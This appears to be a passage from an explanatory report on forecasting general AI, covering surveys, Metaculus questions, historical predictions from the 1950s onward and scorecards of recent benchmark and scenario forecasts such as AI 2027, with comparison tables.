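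LEAP also includes questions that resolve sooner. In April 2026, the best measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, and eight hours in 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take at least 2.4 years. METR had found no sign of such a slowdown. Panellists might have had good reasons to expect one, but extending the first forecast at the same rate gives eight hours in 2027. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028 and the public in 2037.

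Another LEAP question offered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A commenter argued that the institute had misreported these results, because the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to reality. If every panellist expected moderate progress but thought that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer for that scenario would still be 23%.

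The averages also conceal large disagreements among experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

### Metaculus and its resolution criteria

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish a forecast and revise it at any time. It scores users when questions resolve, and its community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions. The community forecast can therefore respond to news within hours, while AI Impacts took almost two years to publish its 2024 survey.

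Its main question on general AI requires a single system to pass four tests:

- convince judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation that may include images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

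The question resolves only when a system has passed all four tests, so the date depends on the hardest. If AI is certain to pass three of them by 2027 but does not reach an even chance of building the car until 2032, the median is 2032. A system that could do all office work but lacked the dexterity to build the car would not count. But a system that passed every test might still be unable to run a project for a month, so the question could resolve before general AI arrives. At the end of 2024, the community median was about 2031.

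Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot. A single system must score well on a school mathematics exam, correctly answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, succeed at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a conversation test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a competition last held in 2019. AI could have these abilities for some time before anybody runs all the tests on a single system, so forecasters who know this should give a later date than when they expect AI to have them.

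### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

AI researchers know which problems are hard and why. But Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and the median respondent had worked in the same area of AI for only five years. Few could have learned from seeing how their own long-range predictions turned out. Answers also changed with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many respondents worked out a date on the spot.

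Superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. They are good at starting from a base rate and adjusting it for new information, but general AI has no base rate. Their habit of expecting the world to change slowly may also make their forecasts worse when it changes quickly. They expected general AI later than AI experts did in the 2022 tournament, but slightly earlier than the experts in LEAP's 2026 survey.

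Leaders of AI companies have seen models that the public hasn't. This puts them some months ahead, which helps with a forecast for 2027 but hardly with one for 2040. They also have a financial interest in predicting early dates, which attract investors and staff. Even sincere leaders are a biased sample, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to start a company to build it. Still, by Todd's count, leaders' forecasts were closer than those of the other groups to what happened over the 18 months to October 2026.

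A change in a company leader's forecast may be more informative than the forecast itself, because the leader already had a financial interest before the change. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has been moving his date for general AI closer and now expects it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *‘It’s Soon’* (October 2026). His definition of general AI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a demanding test in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

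Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) describes the figure as provisional. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which don't include discovering general relativity. The two forecasts are compatible because the easier milestone should come first. Legg has been naming 2028 since around 2010, when DeepMind was just starting, so later commercial pressure can't explain the date.

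Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes and does not sell AI models, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Superhuman AI is a higher bar than Legg's, so Sentinel's forecast is at least as aggressive as those of the two DeepMind founders. It is also about twenty years earlier than the dates LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave in the spring, before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

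## Predictions from the 1950s to 2020, checked against events

Most of the dates in the last section are still in the future, so nobody can yet say which group of forecasters was right. But people have been predicting dates since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed.

### The first AI researchers

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would pass for a person with 30% of judges after five minutes of typed conversation. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a person about half the time. Measured against that date, Turing's forecast was about 24 years too early.

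The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder predictions in a November 1957 lecture, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

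Chess took almost forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man, and that it would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds of a real championship.

*ComputerChess History* attributes the delay to researchers underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. Slow hardware probably mattered as much. Simon and Newell had expected computers to succeed with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but Deep Blue relied heavily on searching about 200 million positions a second. A chess player usually has more than 30 legal moves, so looking ahead by one more move for each side multiplies the number of positions by about 1,000. Looking three moves ahead for each side means checking about a billion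 positions, which would take Deep Blue five seconds and a machine checking 100 positions a second almost four months.

The date the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s but mattered to few mathematicians. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026, is clearly important. The music prediction has no agreed test. Sandberg (1997), in the same online discussion as Crocker, suggested that David Cope's composing program EMI might qualify, but thought "computer assisted composition" described it better.

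The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the predictions within months. Bellman (1958), in a *Letter to the Editor*, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, took Bellman to mean that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon still stood by them in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), where he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The predictions were right that computers could eventually do these things, but wrong about how soon.

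Simon also predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant general AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But that doesn't excuse the forecast, because people can have a comparative advantage over machines that are better at every job, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon's list of the jobs where people would keep this advantage has held up much better than his date. It consisted of manual work in rough surroundings, operating machinery such as earth-movers, and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

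The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast several times. In 1959, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that this would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962, he named 1978 as the year when machines would design better machines and set off an explosion in science. In 1965, he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity, before the century ended. By 1970, his date was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 16 years later in the eight years since 1962. That isn't unreasonable, since the median in Davidson's simplest base-rate model also moves two years later for each year without success.

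### The forecast attributed to Minsky

In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers supposedly told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic.

Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal at the time. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

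Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. That range would almost certainly be right, but it is too wide to plan with. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky expressing this view before 1981, so Minsky's later account is weak evidence of what he thought in 1970.

Minsky's signed writings were also optimistic, though less extreme. In 1961, at 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967, he was convinced that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation." Neither "substantially" nor "a generation" has an exact meaning, and this kind of vagueness often makes old forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many long-range forecasts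 were too vague to judge.

### Forecasts from computing power

Early optimism had faded by the mid-1970s. The commercial boom of the early 1980s mostly involved expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Muehlhauser reports that the largest collection of forecasts includes only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated hardware trends until computers matched it.

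In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second and expected a $1,000 personal computer to match it around 2030. By 2020, consumer graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 could perform more than ten trillion arithmetic operations a second, but no human-level AI ran on them.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied largely on the trend in hardware. In 1993, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. In the same essay, he allowed for a later date, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, when he predicts a computer will pass the Turing test. His version of the test is much harder than Turing's, with interviews lasting hours,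 so GPT-4's five-minute conversations don't show whether a computer can pass it.

| Prediction | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: computer passes for a person with 30% of judges | About 2000 | By 2024 | About 24 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 for a minor one, 2026 at the latest for a major one | 29 to 59 years |
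| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test | Can't be scored |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology in the form of programs | 1967 | Has not happened | At least 59 years |
| Simon, 1960: any human work | 1980 | Has not happened | At least 46 years |
| Good, 1962: machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Has not happened | At least 48 years |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Has not happened | At least 26 years |
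| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | Around 1997 | Arguable | About 30 years or more |
| Attributed to Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Has not happened | At least 48 years, but Minsky denied it |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Has not happened | At least 22 years |
| Moravec, 1988: brain-level computing for $1,000 | About 2030 | By 2020 | About 10 years too late |
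| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | **Open** | – |
| Kurzweil: long Turing test | 2029 | **Open** | – |

Chess took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted, and "any work" has so far taken more than three times as long as predicted. If a forecast of general AI in two years is wrong by a factor of four, general AI will arrive in eight years, so these errors don't mean that today's forecasts will also be off by thirty years. The table overstates how badly people forecast, because a prediction like Simon's is famous partly for having failed.

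### Armstrong and Sotala's database

A fairer test would use every published forecast. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) came closest to this, using 257 AI predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. If a forecast was about partial or superhuman AI, he used its date unchanged. For phrases such as "during this century", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or a deadline.

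The most common forecasts were for 16 to 25 years ahead. These made up 36% of the total, with 21 of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is soon enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster's career will be over before anyone can call it wrong. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups' forecasts looked like the 15 that had already failed.

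Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. That option covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures using the forecasters' actual fields.

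| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People working on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though the numbers are small. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

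The resemblance to failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year sets and one of the thirty-year sets. Ten-year forecasts then make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed forecasts should therefore tend to have shorter periods than the full set. If they don't, recent forecasters must have been choosing shorter periods than earlier ones did.

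### AI Impacts' check and the lifetime hypothesis

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results, forecasts that weren't about general AI, and repeat forecasts by one person within ten years, then added some missing forecasts, for a total of 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* replaces Armstrong's midpoints with two dates, the latest year for which a forecaster implied that AI was unlikely and the earliest for which they implied that it was likely. The medians were 2033 and 2037, close to Armstrong's 2030.

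Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI to be a similar number of years away, which suggests that forecasters had learned little from the passing decades. The exceptions were the six forecasts made before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. This would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Some people suspect that forecasters place AI just within their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from death. Kelly (2007) turned this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly found that people who predicted uploading human minds into computers expected it around the time they turned seventy, but nobody kept the data.

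If the same were true of general AI, a forecaster aged 30 would predict a wait about forty years longer than one aged 70 would. Age would then correlate strongly and negatively with the predicted wait, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* allows that the hypothesis might still hold for mind uploading, which could prevent a death more directly than general AI could.

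Any collection of published statements has a more serious bias because, as MIRI acknowledged, people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a date. Surveys of similar people who had not volunteered a forecast gave dates about ten years later. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that selection makes AI experts' forecasts too early by decades, because optimists are also more likely to enter the field. The 65 forecasts also aren't very diverse. Muehlhauser traced 46 of them to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

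### Sceptics and surprises

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that a field's leaders may be too excited about it to see its difficulties. That fits Simon but not Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 workshop where AI research began. In 1963, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 discussion, Minsky had bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could read print faster than a person if programmed properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

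The first survey of researchers also gave later dates than the famous quotations. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group has been right so far. Most respondents were too early, but the median forecast of about 50 years was longer than in most modern surveys.

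Other people were too pessimistic. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have it. Machine translation has since become routine.

The board game Go is the clearest case of experts underestimating the pace of progress. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating the best players might take ten years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave about the same figure by extrapolating the programs' recent progress. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The progress Bostrom extrapolated had come from small teams using earlier methods. DeepMind combined search with neural networks that learned from human games and self-play, and it had far more computing power.

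AI Impacts' 2016 survey, conducted a few months later, produced some forecasts that were too late and others that were too early. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They also expected it to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2026, but Asterisk dates that to 2022. They expected AI to play *Angry Birds* better than the best humans in 2020 and fold laundry as well as the best humans in 2021, but it had done neither by those dates.

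Forecasts on Metaculus did not clearly overestimate or underestimate the pace of AI progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress on the site in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a check of 64 resolved questions, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

Self-driving cars took longer than their developers predicted. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

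AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself, with fully known rules and a clear winner each time, and its losses harmed nobody. Self-driving cars have to deal with other people and with rare situations that no simulator fully reproduces. They also have to be far more reliable. A car that completes 99% of its trips safely still needs a driver, whereas winning 60% of games against the champion is enough to make a Go program the best player in the world.

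Even proving that a car is safe takes years. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance, and a major software change could make the earlier miles less relevant.

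### Mechanisms and dates

Simon and Newell based their dates on a few early programs and on how fast research seemed to be moving. They named a method, heuristics, but had no estimate of how much progress chess required. Good described in detail how one machine could design a better one, but said the year he gave was a guess. The models in earlier sections still use his mechanism, though all his predicted dates have passed.

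Shannon gave no date, but in 1961 he thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component has a function that anyone can easily describe. Neural networks fit this description reasonably well, although today's run on conventional chips.

Moravec's forecast linked a mechanism to a date, so people could check its parts separately. The hardware arrived ahead of schedule, but human-level AI did not come with it, so his mistake was to assume that enough computing power to run a mind would soon be enough to build one. Bio Anchors later tried to correct this by estimating the computation needed for training.

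Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between grind and insight. People can predict grind, such as the steady improvement of chips, fairly well, but such a forecast works for general AI only if no new ideas are needed. Their example of an insight nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the hypothesis's age, then 153 years, hinted that a solution probably wasn't close. The proof came 14 years later, with help from AI. If AI can produce insights by working through far more ideas than people could, some of what was unpredictable in 2012 may now depend on computing power, which forecasters can measure.

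## Forecasts made since 2021, scored

Most of the predictions in the last section came from individuals who gave a date but no probability. Since 2021, several organisers have asked groups of forecasters for probabilities on questions with fixed deadlines and written rules for settling them. Many of those deadlines have passed. Most of the questions are about test scores, company revenue and other figures anyone can look up, and few are about general AI.

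### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. The two most notable were MATH, a set of competition problems that his research group had compiled, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The others tested recognition of videos and of images altered to fool the model. As Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) explains, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for accurate forecasts.

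| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but AI passed 50% in the first year. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave AI about one chance in four of scoring above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

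The size of the MATH error also depended on luck. The model Minerva's 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been too optimistic if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both reasonably near the middle. The Metaculus community did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result. Steinhardt also checked the reasoning he had published with his forecasts. He had named most of the improvements that occurred but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He cautions that two results are very few to judge a forecaster by.

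### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 172 questions that have resolved so far. One was about an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. According to the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), this also settled a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano in Yudkowsky's favour.

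| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events that a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should occasionally happen. Four such surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they are not independent, because better language models raised all the scores.

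The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a formula. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the formula.

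### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
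| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

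Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The forecasters underestimated it partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion.

The respondents were unusually bullish about AI: half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy over one year is a poor guide to whose date for general AI to believe, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

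### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who came third in that survey, published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026. The longest 50% time horizon was then just under five hours. She expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went a little higher because recent growth looked faster.

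Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 lasted less than two months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, slightly below METR's first estimate. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the original forecast required the horizon to double about every six months, while reaching 100 hours would require it to double about every three.

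The conclusion that Cotra's horizon forecast missed rests on her own judgement, because METR could not reliably measure horizons that long with its existing tasks. Her forecast the same day that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year looks much more accurate. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, a pace that would take it to about 167 by then.

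Cotra also chose ten concrete tasks, five she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment from August.

| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
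| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a cheap visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

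Overall, she judged that AI was passing these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and published a scorecard in October 2026. On the two benchmarks in the table, his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
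| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

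Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can be near zero shortly before AI masters it. His forecast that the time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 was on track in October, but his median forecast for revenue, $225 billion, may prove too high.

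The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

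Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Few people predicted the breakthrough, but Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### *AI 2027* and "What 2026 Looks Like"

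*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story with hundreds of details, and its authors never expected all of them to be right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Its authors therefore expected events to run somewhat slower than the story.

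The grades in the table come from the AI Futures Project, which scored its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and an August update. The figure for revenue in September 2026 comes from Todd.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far too fast |
| 80% time horizon grows fast enough for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace through 2025 | Right |
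| Leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| Personal-assistant agents appear but few people use them | They did, and few people used them | Right |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months in early 2026 | Wrong |
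| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on the ECI | Roughly right |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Wrong |
| Leading company can keep out major criminal hacking groups | Not yet | Wrong |
| The public becomes much more concerned about AI | No rise in the chosen poll | The largest numerical error |

The time-horizon verdict needs a qualification because the originally published graph contained a mistake. Progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph.

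For each numerical prediction, the authors calculated how fast events had moved relative to the story. In February 2026, the combined figure was about 65% of the story's pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power; a plain average gave 75%. In August, they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. But they had also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow, and this may explain some of the increase.

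AI's speedup of AI research is the most important number in the *AI 2027* scenario and has been the hardest to grade. Nobody can observe it directly, so its grade changes with each new estimate. An *AI 2027* author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this item scored only 17%, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting point. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

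Kokotajlo wrote his earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before ChatGPT. Alexander graded it in April 2025 and found it mostly right. He was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he was not a neutral judge, but the errors he lists are specific.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| AI beats people at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025 | Late 2022 |
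| AI-written propaganda becomes widespread | It had not by April 2025 |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast general AI by 2027, has a similarly mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of its main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. One prediction, that open-source models would fade away, was clearly wrong.

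### Predictions that AI has not met

Most of the best-publicised short-range forecasts have come true late or not at all. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. One of the misses was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

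The other three misses are recent. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce.

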